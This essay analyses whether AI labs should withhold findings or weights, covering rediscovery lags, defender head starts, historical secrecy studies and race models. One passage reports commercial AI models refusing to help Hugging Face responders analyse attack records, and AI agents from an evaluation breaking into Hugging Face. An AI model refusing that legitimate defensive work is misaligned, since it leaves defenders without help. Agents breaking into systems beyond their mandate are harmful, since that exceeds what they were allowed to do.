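With narrower ranges, controlled access was the best option in only 8% of cases and minimally restricted weights in fewer than 1%. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the mechanisms and did not estimate them from data, so these shares are not probabilities. Controlled access will seem about as attractive as safeguarded release only to readers who consider extreme values plausible.

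Adversaries' speed matters less than the paper's title suggests, and less than opportunistic misuse. Controlled access's share of wins falls from 25% when adversaries' speed is in the slowest quarter of its range to 13% when it is in the fastest. That share rises from 3% to 38% between the lowest and highest quarters of opportunistic misuse. The assumed benefits of openness matter almost as much as misuse. Knowing exactly how long withholding delays a hostile state might therefore not be enough for a lab to decide whether to withhold.

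An incident in July 2026 shows restriction slowing defenders. AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, whose response team wanted AI help with more than 17,000 of the agents' recorded actions. According to Commey, commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The obstacle was a safeguard rather than a withheld model, but it had the effect Commey describes. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

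### From weights to findings

Waiting times work the same way for findings as for weights. Rates still add, the comparison of λ_S with λ_D still holds, and the window formula applies to a web browser flaw as well as to an AI model. The drawbacks and benefits of release transfer less easily.

Many people can use downloaded weights, but a better training method is useful only to those who train models. Publishing one would do little for opportunistic criminals, whose misuse is the strongest argument for control in the simulations, or for volunteer software maintainers, whose work is a large part of the argument for openness. Other AI developers would get most of the benefit. The best-funded are the most likely to find the method themselves, so withholding it mainly delays universities and small companies.

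A working attack on banking software is closer to Commey's case, because criminals can use it as soon as they read it. But a paper can't have built-in refusals. The lab can leave out details, but that slows down careful defenders as well as attackers. A lab can also keep a training method secret and sell access to the resulting model, which gives customers much of the benefit. The public therefore loses less when a lab withholds a training method than when it withholds a model.

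### *The Oracle's Gambit*

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies the defender-first window in more detail, again for model releases. It considers a lab with a new AI model that is good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The lab can release the model to everyone, give it to defenders some weeks before everyone else, or keep it from both attackers and defenders.

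Defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait for users to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and build a working attack, or work backwards from a patch that defenders have shipped. Each step has a fixed chance of success per week, which depends on the AI model that side is using. If the chance is κ, the step takes 1/κ weeks on average. The rates that Landolt and colleagues assign to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, imply these average times for a single flaw:

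| Who has the newer model | Attackers have a working attack | Defenders ship a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If both sides get the newer model, both speed up, but attackers stay ahead because they have fewer steps to complete. Attackers also stay ahead if neither side gets it. Defenders get ahead only if they receive the model first. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders' welfare depends on the gap between the two sides' abilities and hardly at all on the level they share. In their calculations, releasing a series of increasingly capable models to everyone made attacks more frequent and left defenders about as well off as before.

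With two flaws to repair, the lab's best choice was a head start of 24 weeks, which made attacks about a fifth less frequent than under immediate public release. With one flaw, 12 weeks was enough. Landolt and colleagues repeated the calculation with 150 random variations of the rates for each of four successive model releases. Some head start was best in 80% to 95% of the variations.

The exact number of days is not very reliable, because a panel of five AI personas, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly rates from test results, and Landolt and colleagues assumed a cost of delay. More importantly, they leave competition between labs to later work, so the attackers in their paper can't get an equivalent model elsewhere during the window. At Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 a year, sophisticated adversaries would have a 35% chance of finding a substitute within 168 days. If finding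 one took them three months on average, the chance would be 84%.

Anthropic tried such a window in April 2026, when its Project Glasswing gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the public release, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. Defenders can evidently make good use of a head start, but it is harder to tell how many of these flaws attackers would have found in the meantime.

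### Delays on record

In 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the largest version's weights for 264 days. About six months after the announcement, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers at Brown University, released a model of the same size, using roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Withholding the weights therefore delayed people who could only download a model by about six months, and the last eleven weeks of waiting achieved little. The method was public from the start, so the six-month delay reflects how long outsiders took to rebuild a model using a known method.

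GPT-3 took longer to spread. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022) traced the models that resembled it after OpenAI described it in May 2020. The computing power it required, far more than GPT-2 had needed, kept most imitators out. Meta's OPT-175B, a deliberate replication, appeared 23 months later. Other large labs built comparable models sooner, mostly by developing published research in their own way instead of copying GPT-3. DeepMind had trained one, Gopher, by the end of 2020 but did not announce it until December 2021, so for a year anyone who judged OpenAI's lead by rivals' announcements would have overestimated it.

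OpenAI withheld o1's training method, but DeepSeek released R1 only 130 days after o1 appeared, and had shown a preview after ten weeks. Nathan Lambert writes in the newsletter Interconnects that DeepSeek turned to reasoning models extremely quickly, ahead of many American companies. It could do so partly because it already had most of what it needed.

However, the 130 days start from o1's launch. Reuters had reported on an early form of the project, then called Q*, in November 2023, 14 months before R1. OpenAI probably kept its lead for much longer while outsiders had only rumours than it did once they could see what o1 could do.

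### How far behind the followers are

Several groups now estimate lags for whole models. They take a model's score on a set of tests and count back to the date when a leading model first scored as well. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) applies this method to open-weight models, using Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of the index for cybersecurity. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares individual models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4. Commey reports estimates by CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI).

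| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models with the best models | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open-weight models with closed ones since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, models since 2023 | Chinese models with American ones | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
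| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 with leading American models | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models with closed ones on cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | The best open-weight model with closed ones on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because labs can tune their models to public tests. CAISI's estimate of DeepSeek V4's lag is longer than DeepSeek's own, and is based on nine sets of tests, including two that DeepSeek could not have seen in advance. When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, Lambert thought the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was less impressed, pointing out in *On Kimi K3* that the model's unofficial score on Epoch AI's index lay exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, and that its test results seemed better than its practical performance.

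An average can also hide a long lag in the ability that matters most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The strongest models achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and a criminal may need only one success.

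These lags already include the effect of American labs' secrecy, so the table measures roughly how long it takes to catch up by the remaining routes. Google DeepMind's reported embargo of up to six months on some papers is about as long as these lags. By the time such a paper appears, open models may perform as well as Google's did when the embargo began.

The lags are still a poor guide to how long a particular finding would stay secret, because a lab can match a rival's score without rediscovering its method. Most estimates also start from a model's release, although its developer had the model earlier. And people who can download a model may not be able to afford to run it. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3.

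Lags also don't show what would happen if American labs changed their behaviour. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that this is the question to ask. They separate the abilities that Chinese labs develop with their own chips, people and data from those they derive from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, spying and other means. Closing those routes could lengthen a four-month lag considerably if most of a rival's progress is derived, but if most of it is homegrown, the lag would shrink as soon as American labs slowed down. The proportions matter especially because labs short of chips rely on other ways to keep up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

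### When a few months are enough

A delay prevents harm when somebody uses it to prepare. Suppose a finding would let criminals do 10 units of harm a month until defenders finish a repair, which takes *F* months. If the lab publishes at once and defenders start work that day, the total harm is 10*F*. If defenders learn of the finding *L* months before criminals do, the harm falls to 10(*F* − *L*), or to nothing if *L* is at least *F*.

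The 4.6-month head start from the first example prevents all 40 units of harm if the repair takes four months, but only 46 of 600 units if it takes five years. If the lab tells nobody, defenders start the repair only when the finding comes out, and criminals still have *F* months to exploit it. Withholding the finding then delays the harm without reducing it, unless the lab can make the repair itself.

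A short delay can give defenders time to patch software flaws. In the calculation based on Landolt and colleagues' rates, defenders with Mythos Preview ship a patch after about 10 weeks. Landolt and colleagues allow another nine weeks for users to install it, because software companies take about 63 days on average to fix a flaw. The total of 19 weeks, or a little over four months, is shorter than Barry's lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. But it leaves little margin, and it assumes that defenders start on the first day and have only one flaw to fix. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes AISI's warning that defenders "have a short window to prepare" before open models match today's best closed ones.

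Encryption takes much longer to replace. In 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, published new methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and it has proposed to stop allowing the old ones after 2035. If a lab discovered a general way to break a widely used standard, six months of secrecy would protect only the few systems whose owners could replace them in that time. Everyone else would need secrecy for far longer than any of the measured lags.

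Defenders can't patch against a cheaper training method, so delaying its publication helps only if the leading lab uses its lead to reduce the dangers, such as by running more safety tests without falling behind. If the lab builds a bigger model instead, it gains a commercial advantage and the world faces the same dangers a few months later. When the finding is a new trick for getting round a model's refusals, labs can retrain the models on their own servers, but the copies people have already downloaded will stay vulnerable.

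### When AI systems repeat the discovery

In the opening example, the rival's own research produced the finding at a rate of 1 a year. If AI systems tripled that rate, the rival would wait 3.4 months without publication and 2.2 months with it. Withholding would delay the rival by about 1.2 months instead of 4.6.

Something similar may already be happening with security flaws. Landolt and colleagues argue that the usual practice of telling a software maker first and the public about 90 days later works only if attackers don't find the flaw independently in the meantime. AI agents can now search for the same flaw cheaply in many places at once. The time attackers need to turn a published patch into an attack has also fallen from days or weeks to hours.

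A finding that an AI model produces easily may stay secret only until others have an equally good model. If a leading model can find a flaw in an afternoon today, an open-weight model may be able to do so six or seven months from now, at the current lag. Many groups would then gain the ability to find it at the same time. Commey's formulas don't capture this because they assume that groups find substitutes independently. A lab that expects this could treat the next strong open-weight release as the deadline for repairs.

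Withheld findings about training should take longer to rediscover, because an AI system can propose a hundred methods in a day but someone still has to test them on expensive chips. AI systems also speed up defenders' work by writing and testing patches, but users don't install those patches any sooner. If installation continues to take nine weeks, a shorter delay in publication will leave many users exposed, even when an AI system writes the patch on the first day.

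## What secrecy costs the country that practises it

A lab that withholds a finding to slow a foreign rival also withholds it from universities, start-ups and software maintainers at home. If secrecy slows the home country more than it slows the rival, the country ends up with a smaller lead than it would have had with open publication.

Suppose a country makes *H* units of progress a month and its rival makes *V*. Secrecy reduces the country's progress by a share *a* and the rival's by a share *b*. The country then loses *aH* a month and the rival loses *bV*, so secrecy backfires when

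*aH* > *bV*.

Suppose the country makes 10 units of progress a month (*H*) and its rival makes 8 (*V*). If secrecy slows the country by 10%, it loses 1 unit a month, so secrecy backfires if the rival loses less than 1 unit, or 12.5% of its progress. A much larger domestic loss can still leave the country further ahead. If secrecy slows the country by 30% and the rival by 50%, the country loses 3 units a month but the rival loses 4, so the country's lead grows faster than it would without secrecy. Evidence that secrecy hurts domestic researchers therefore doesn't show that it backfires unless there is also evidence about its effect on the rival.

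This test suits a government that wants to stay ahead. A government that cares mainly about prosperity at home might reject secrecy even if it widened the lead. One that fears attacks would also ask whether secrecy delays defenders more than adversaries, as in Commey's model.

### Security by accomplishment

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American science to build better weapons, and some wanted tighter limits on what scientists could publish or tell foreigners. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academies study by a panel under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell. In *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel favored "security by accomplishment" over security by secrecy. It argued that the United States would be safer in the long run if it stayed ahead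 through vigorous research, which depends partly on openness.

Corson's panel concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, and that a significant part of this had damaged national security. But the panel saw no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss. It put far more of the blame on equipment purchases, spying, illegal trade and resale through other countries. It also expected Soviet weapons designers to be slow to use new science, because they were conservative and because secrecy in Soviet military research kept findings from reaching them easily.

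The panel expected secrecy to harm the United States by leaving errors uncorrected, hiding useful results from people in other fields, and driving the best researchers and students away from the subjects that mattered most to defence. In its most striking example, the panel credited the great American superiority in electronics to the free circulation of information about transistors in the early 1950s. The example omits that Japanese companies learned the technology too, and that Sony, which licensed it in the 1950s, became one of American industry's strongest competitors.

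The panel did not want everything to be open. The National Academies report recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all four of these conditions:

1. The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
2. It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit.
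4. The United States is the only source, or any other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Frontier AI meets the first two conditions more clearly than most university research did in 1982. The third is also easier to meet with China than it was with the Soviet Union, because the Corson panel assumed Soviet designers would be slow, whereas DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 within months. A training recipe also resembles what the panel called know-how, the practical steps without which scientific principles are of little use. The panel thought this sometimes deserved as much protection as weapons. Yet many AI findings fail the fourth condition, because Chinese labs have already found them or soon will. By the Corson report's standard, the case for restricting an AI finding therefore depends largely on whether anyone else has it.

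### What American law leaves open

President Reagan cited Corson's work in a September 1985 directive, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, known as NSDD-189. The directive made it government policy to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency that funds the research must classify it, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the money. The policy applies to federally funded work, basic or applied, whose results scientists ordinarily publish. It excludes proprietary research, such as a company's private work on its training methods, and doesn't oblige anyone to publish.

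Universities welcomed the directive, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary on it, warned of a loophole. The directive's last sentence allows restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", which include export-control law, although the panel had advised against using export controls on borderline university research. The writer Harold Relyea later judged that the directive reflected the panel's advice only imperfectly (cited in Federation of American Scientists, 2012). Universities still rely on the directive. Stanford University's guidance, *Fundamental Research* (2021, updated 2025), interprets it as exempting open research from "deemed export" rules, which treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

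The export regulations have their own broad exemption. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Published* rule, as it stood in August 2026, unclassified technology and software fall outside the main export regulations once the public can obtain them and pass them on freely. Posting them on a public website or distributing them at an open conference is enough. The exemption also covers a manuscript that a researcher intends to publish and sends to foreign co-authors or journal editors. Some encryption software and some computer files for making guns remain controlled even after publication. A companion rule in the Code's 2023 edition exempts the results of fundamental research that researchers intend to publish.

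An American lab can usually publish a training method without an export licence, and engineers in China can read it the same day. If the lab withholds the method, it loses this exemption and may need a licence to share it abroad. But the law mostly lets the lab decide whether to publish.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

In the 1940s, the American government barred thousands of inventors from publishing their work. If an official thought a patent application could help the enemy, the Patent Office ordered the inventor to keep it secret and suspended the patent. Inventors could not appeal, and disclosure could bring two years in prison. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the effects of these orders, which covered more than 11,000 applications in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. During the war, about one application in 25 received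 an order, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015.

Gross compared companies' patenting before and after the war by the share of their wartime applications that had been made secret. Companies with a high share were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It came mainly from companies with fewer than 20 patents before 1940 and from those without government contracts for war research. Patent records can't show whether these companies invented less or just stopped applying for patents. Gross leans towards the first explanation because small companies reacted more, even though large ones would find it easier to rely on trade secrets.

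The government lifted nearly all the orders together in November 1945, so an application from 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one from early 1945 for only a few months. Gross used this difference to measure the effect of secrecy on other inventors, comparing secret patents with others from the same year and field. After this adjustment, secret patents from 1945 held by companies without war contracts were nearly 15% more likely than those from 1940 to receive a later citation. The gap appeared in patents that other inventors filed three or four years later and then faded, which suggests that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not suppress the ideas permanently. Patents from war contractors showed no such loss. The contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, and they had the government as a customer.

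The orders did keep the inventions out of public view. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became markedly more common in other patents and in books only from 1945. Gross measured the harm secrecy did at home but did not test whether it slowed progress in Germany or Japan, so the study does not show that secrecy did more harm than good. Part of the harm came from lost patent rights and sales. An AI lab that chooses secrecy can still sell access to its model, so the damage to follow-on work is more relevant to AI than the damage to the companies that received the orders.

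### Science divided after 1914

When the Allies and the Central Powers, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary, cut most of their scientific ties during the First World War, researchers lost access to findings from the other side or received them late. Before the war, Harvard's library received one German chemistry journal 26 days after publication; in 1917 it took about 500 days. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926.

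In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used papers from 160 leading journals and lists of the world's university scientists, and found that the share of citations going to recent research from the opposing camp fell by about 85% after the First World War began. Citations to the opposing camp's pre-war work did not fall disproportionately, so the main cause was probably lack of access rather than a political refusal to cite the enemy.

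Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had depended on the best research from the other camp with those who had depended on the best from home. American biochemists, for example, had relied more on foreign work than American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on the other camp also produced less Nobel-nominated work and fewer new concepts that later appeared in patents. Losing access to the top 1% of research did at least twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3%, and the most productive scientists lost the most papers.

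Such results, often cited as evidence for openness, also support using secrecy as a weapon. When a country withholds its best work, foreign scientists who rely on it produce less, which is what a government hopes will happen to its rival. The split hurt both sides because both withheld their work. If only one had done so, its scientists could have kept reading the other side's journals.

The study does not show which camp lost more, because it mainly compares scientists who relied on foreign research with those who didn't. For AI, it implies that if American labs withheld their frontier findings, Chinese labs would suffer to the extent that they depend on those findings and cannot replace them. Chinese labs depend on them much less than they did in 2017. American labs would also lose if China stopped publishing in return, since American developers now use Chinese methods such as GRPO.

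### Patents published sooner

Until 2000, an American patent application could stay secret until the Patent Office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. A new law required most applications filed from November 29, 2000 to be published 18 months after filing. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose this change, arguing it would harm inventors.

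Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) found the opposite in *Patent Publication and Innovation*. They matched 316,563 American patents with European patents on the same inventions. Europe had always published at 18 months, so a change that affected only the American patent in a pair was probably due to the new law. In their 2023 version, they estimate that the law brought publication forward by about a year and a half, down from two years in the earlier version.

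After the law took effect, American patents received 14.7% more citations over ten years than expected from European patents on the same inventions, and the first few citations came 25% to 29% sooner. Patents on loosely related inventions became more alike, while the most similar ones became less alike, which suggests that inventors built on each other's work more and duplicated it less. Companies in fields that had had the longest publication delays spent more on research. Publication about 16 months earlier was associated with a 4% rise in a company's research spending.

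Of the three studies, this one best supports the comparison, because Hegde and colleagues counted citations from American and European patents separately. Citations rose in both, but more in American patents, so earlier publication in the United States seems to have helped inventors there more than those in Europe. However, the European twins were already public, so the law gave Americans an easier way to find inventions that Europeans could already read about at home. The study can't show what foreigners would have gained from a first disclosure.

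AI researchers in San Francisco and Hangzhou read the same papers on the same websites, usually in English, so publishing at home gives Americans no similar advantage. A patent owner also keeps the legal right to stop others from using an invention after it is published, but a lab that publishes an unpatented method has no such right. Labs forced to publish might therefore spend less on research rather than more.

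### American companies on Chinese models

American academics and start-ups are in a similar position to the companies outside the wartime contracts. They can rent a leading American model, but they can't study how its developer trained it or build directly on the method. Some have turned to foreign research instead. Ai2 and the Berkeley group that reproduced part of R1, for example, used DeepSeek's published methods. As long as Chinese labs keep publishing, American secrecy hinders these researchers less than it otherwise would.

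In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting downloadable, open-weight Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that replacing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

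Their report is more about model weights than research findings. If OpenAI published its whole training recipe tomorrow, DoorDash would still have no new model to download, and few companies could afford to train one from the recipe. The dependence is evidence of what happens when American companies stop releasing their best models, a decision they made largely for commercial reasons, but it shows little about what a country loses by withholding a dangerous finding.

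It is also unclear how much the users have lost. They have a capable model at a low price, and they keep the copy they downloaded even if its developer stops releasing new ones. Their loss is the risk that something goes wrong later, for example because a model has hidden flaws or because China restricts the next one, as Beijing's draft export controls might allow.

### The case for American open models

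The ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project began in August 2025 in response to this dependence. Its founder, Nathan Lambert, then at Ai2, argued that the United States had led in AI because it was the centre of open research, and that researchers would gather around Chinese models if American ones stayed closed. He called for American open-model labs with at least 10,000 advanced chips. The Trump administration had made a similar case in its AI Action Plan in July, arguing that open models keep start-ups from depending on a single supplier, suit companies with data they can't send to outsiders, and let academics run rigorous experiments.

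Lambert's proposal does well in the comparison if the new models only match the best Chinese ones. A Chinese lab would learn little from an American model no better than its own. American users would get a supplier they trust, and American researchers would get the data and code that Chinese labs usually withhold. The gain at home would also be modest, since Americans can already download the Chinese models. An open model that was clearly ahead would offer Americans much more, but it would also offer more to Chinese labs, as Meta's early Llama models did.

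The proposal therefore gives no reason for a leading lab to publish its newest findings. A government could fund open models a few months behind the frontier and still welcome secrecy at the frontier.

### What the leading labs lose by closing

Defenders of secrecy reply that it does little harm at home because a few companies now do most of the important work. Stanford HAI found that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024. If people outside the leading labs contribute 20% of American progress and secrecy slows them by 30%, American progress falls by only 6%. In the opening example, secrecy would then be worthwhile if it slowed the rival by more than 7.5%.

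The calculation treats the leading labs as one team, though they also withhold findings from each other. If four labs each made a quarter of the discoveries and nothing leaked, each would have to repeat the other three-quarters or do without them. In practice, much leaks when people change jobs, and they move more easily between two labs in San Francisco than between San Francisco and Hangzhou. This helps the case for secrecy, because unpublished knowledge spreads faster at home than abroad, and publication removes that advantage.

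Outsiders also contribute more than a count of models shows. In 2022 Stanford researchers published FlashAttention, a way to run the transformer's attention step faster by moving less data in and out of a chip's main memory, and it soon became a standard tool across the industry. Universities also train the labs' future staff. Corson's panel worried most about this supply of researchers, because students who can't reach the frontier of a subject may choose another. A loss of students would take years to appear, so the strong performance of American labs since 2023 does not rule it out.

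Another reply is that rivals read everything Americans publish and give less back. The Corson panel found a net flow of science towards the Soviet Union. The complaint fits AI less well now that DeepSeek and MiniMax publish detailed accounts of their methods, though they withhold most of their data. But Chinese publication is a reason for American openness only if American secrecy would end it. If Chinese labs would keep publishing regardless, American labs could stop publishing and still read the Chinese papers.

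The result of the comparison depends on the finding. A way to keep a training run stable across tens of thousands of chips is of no direct use to a university, but it could help Alibaba. Withholding it does the United States little harm, apart from the duplicated work at other American labs. None of the three historical studies covers a finding that so few organisations can use.

A method that halves the computing power needed to train a small model is much harder to judge. American universities and start-ups would benefit most, because they have few chips, but Chinese labs would benefit for the same reason. The historical studies are most relevant here, because many people could build on the finding. They give good reason to expect a substantial domestic loss from secrecy, but they can't show whether a Chinese lab would lose more.

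Some findings, such as working instructions for a biological weapon, have hardly any legitimate users. Publishing them would bring almost no domestic benefit, so the evidence that openness helps inventors does not apply to them. Gross left the patents of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, out of his analysis because they differed so much from the rest and stayed secret after 1945. His estimates of the harm from secrecy come from inventions such as radar and synthetic rubber, which had both civilian and military uses.

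## Whether secrecy speeds up or slows down the race

Labs decide how fast and how carefully to work partly by looking at their rivals. Publication speeds everyone up and keeps rivals close behind the leader, so the leader can't pause to check that its system is safe without risking its lead. But if every finding reaches every lab at once, labs have less reason to rush, because none can get ahead by doing so.

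Nobody has measured either effect in real labs. The evidence consists of arguments, mathematical models with assumed inputs, and an experiment in which people played a simplified race.

### Why openness makes it harder to pause

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that open research would make the last stage of a race to superintelligence more closely contested. If all labs have the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front.

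Suppose a lab can finish the controls on its AI only after building the rest of the system, and the controls take six months. A lab with a one-year lead can do this work and still be first, but a lab with a two-month lead would fall behind a less careful rival if it did the same. A leading lab faces the same problem if a safe system runs much more slowly than an unsafe one. A larger group of close rivals is also more likely to include one that goes ahead without safeguards.

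Bostrom's conclusions depend on what a lab shares. Openness about science and code makes the race closer, but it does less harm while advanced AI is far off, because the findings would spread before the final stage anyway. A lab could start open and close later, as OpenAI did. But if a lab can end its openness at any time, rivals can't treat it as a promise to share the benefits of AI. The case for early openness was also stronger in 2017, when the final stage seemed further away.

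Bostrom favored sharing safety methods as long as this doesn't reveal too much else. He also generally welcomed openness about a lab's goals and governance, since rivals who expect to benefit from its success have less reason to race against it. Openness about capabilities, meaning what a lab's systems can do and what it expects next, helps governments and the public prepare, but it may also intensify the race. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) shows in a model that even a safety warning can lead a rival to speed up.

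### How a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this argument. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. The AI works with probability *s*, in which case the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster and everyone gets 0.

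Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below the leader's, which gives it a payoff of at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It stays out of the race when (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, so the safest level at which the leader can still win is

*s* = Δ/*e*,

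or 1 if the fraction is larger than 1.

If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Publishing a finding that halves the lead raises that chance to 80%. But Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing discoveries could build trust. If publication halved the lead but also reduced enmity from 1 to 0.4, the chance of disaster would fall to 50%. In this model, sharing makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

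The paper is better known for a result about what teams know of one another's capabilities, which is separate from whether they share findings. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams. A higher μ means capability matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (μ) | Disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If both know both |
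|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close, has a reason to cut corners. But real labs know a lot about their own abilities, so the last two columns matter more. Learning about the rival increases the risk in two of the four cases and reduces it in one, where enmity and μ are both low.

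Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so that a better score only makes victory more likely. In their model, two states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they learn they are close. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead almost decides the race. The Manhattan Project illustrates the danger of not knowing. The United States was unsure how far Germany had got with an atomic bomb, and Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. Fudenberg and Koh likewise found, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a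 slower pace. A lab that keeps its training methods secret can still disclose what its models can do.

A long lead may push the trailing lab to take more risks, and that lab can cause a disaster too. *Racing to the Precipice* leaves this out because it assumes that only the winner's AI can cause one. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky technology races, finds that a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, but that between bitter enemies the shared risk can be higher when the gap is wide. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Secrecy could let the leader be careful while making its rival reckless, though choices in a simplified game are weak evidence of what a company or government would do.

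### What happens when nobody can get ahead

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about openness. It models three labs during a "takeoff period", from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Slower progress leaves more time to learn about safety. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain, but a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

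| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If all three labs delayed research by one more month, their chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise from 25% to about 27%, a relative increase of about 8.3%. If only one lab delayed, the increase would be a third as large, about 2.8%. That lab would lose 0.25% because its reward would come later and another 2.5% because it would be less likely to win the prize. These losses cancel the gain, so no lab has a reason to slow down alone, and all three race. A common rule would leave their chances of winning unchanged, so they would give up only 0.25%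 to gain 8.3%. The best rule for them therefore slows research until another month of delay would gain them only 0.25%.

Suppose that every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. Gan assumes that all three labs then advance together, so each lab's chance of winning the prize stays at one third however much research it does. Research that would otherwise have brought one lab's AI forward by a month now brings everyone's forward by a third of a month. The lab gains 0.08% from the earlier reward and loses 2.8% from the added danger. This is the same ratio as 0.25 to 8.3, so each lab slows down as much as the common rule would require.

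One lab that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule would. If it cuts its research to 0.06% of its compute, the other two labs cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule would bring. This result concerns the speed of research, so it doesn't apply to a lab that withholds its findings but keeps working at full speed.

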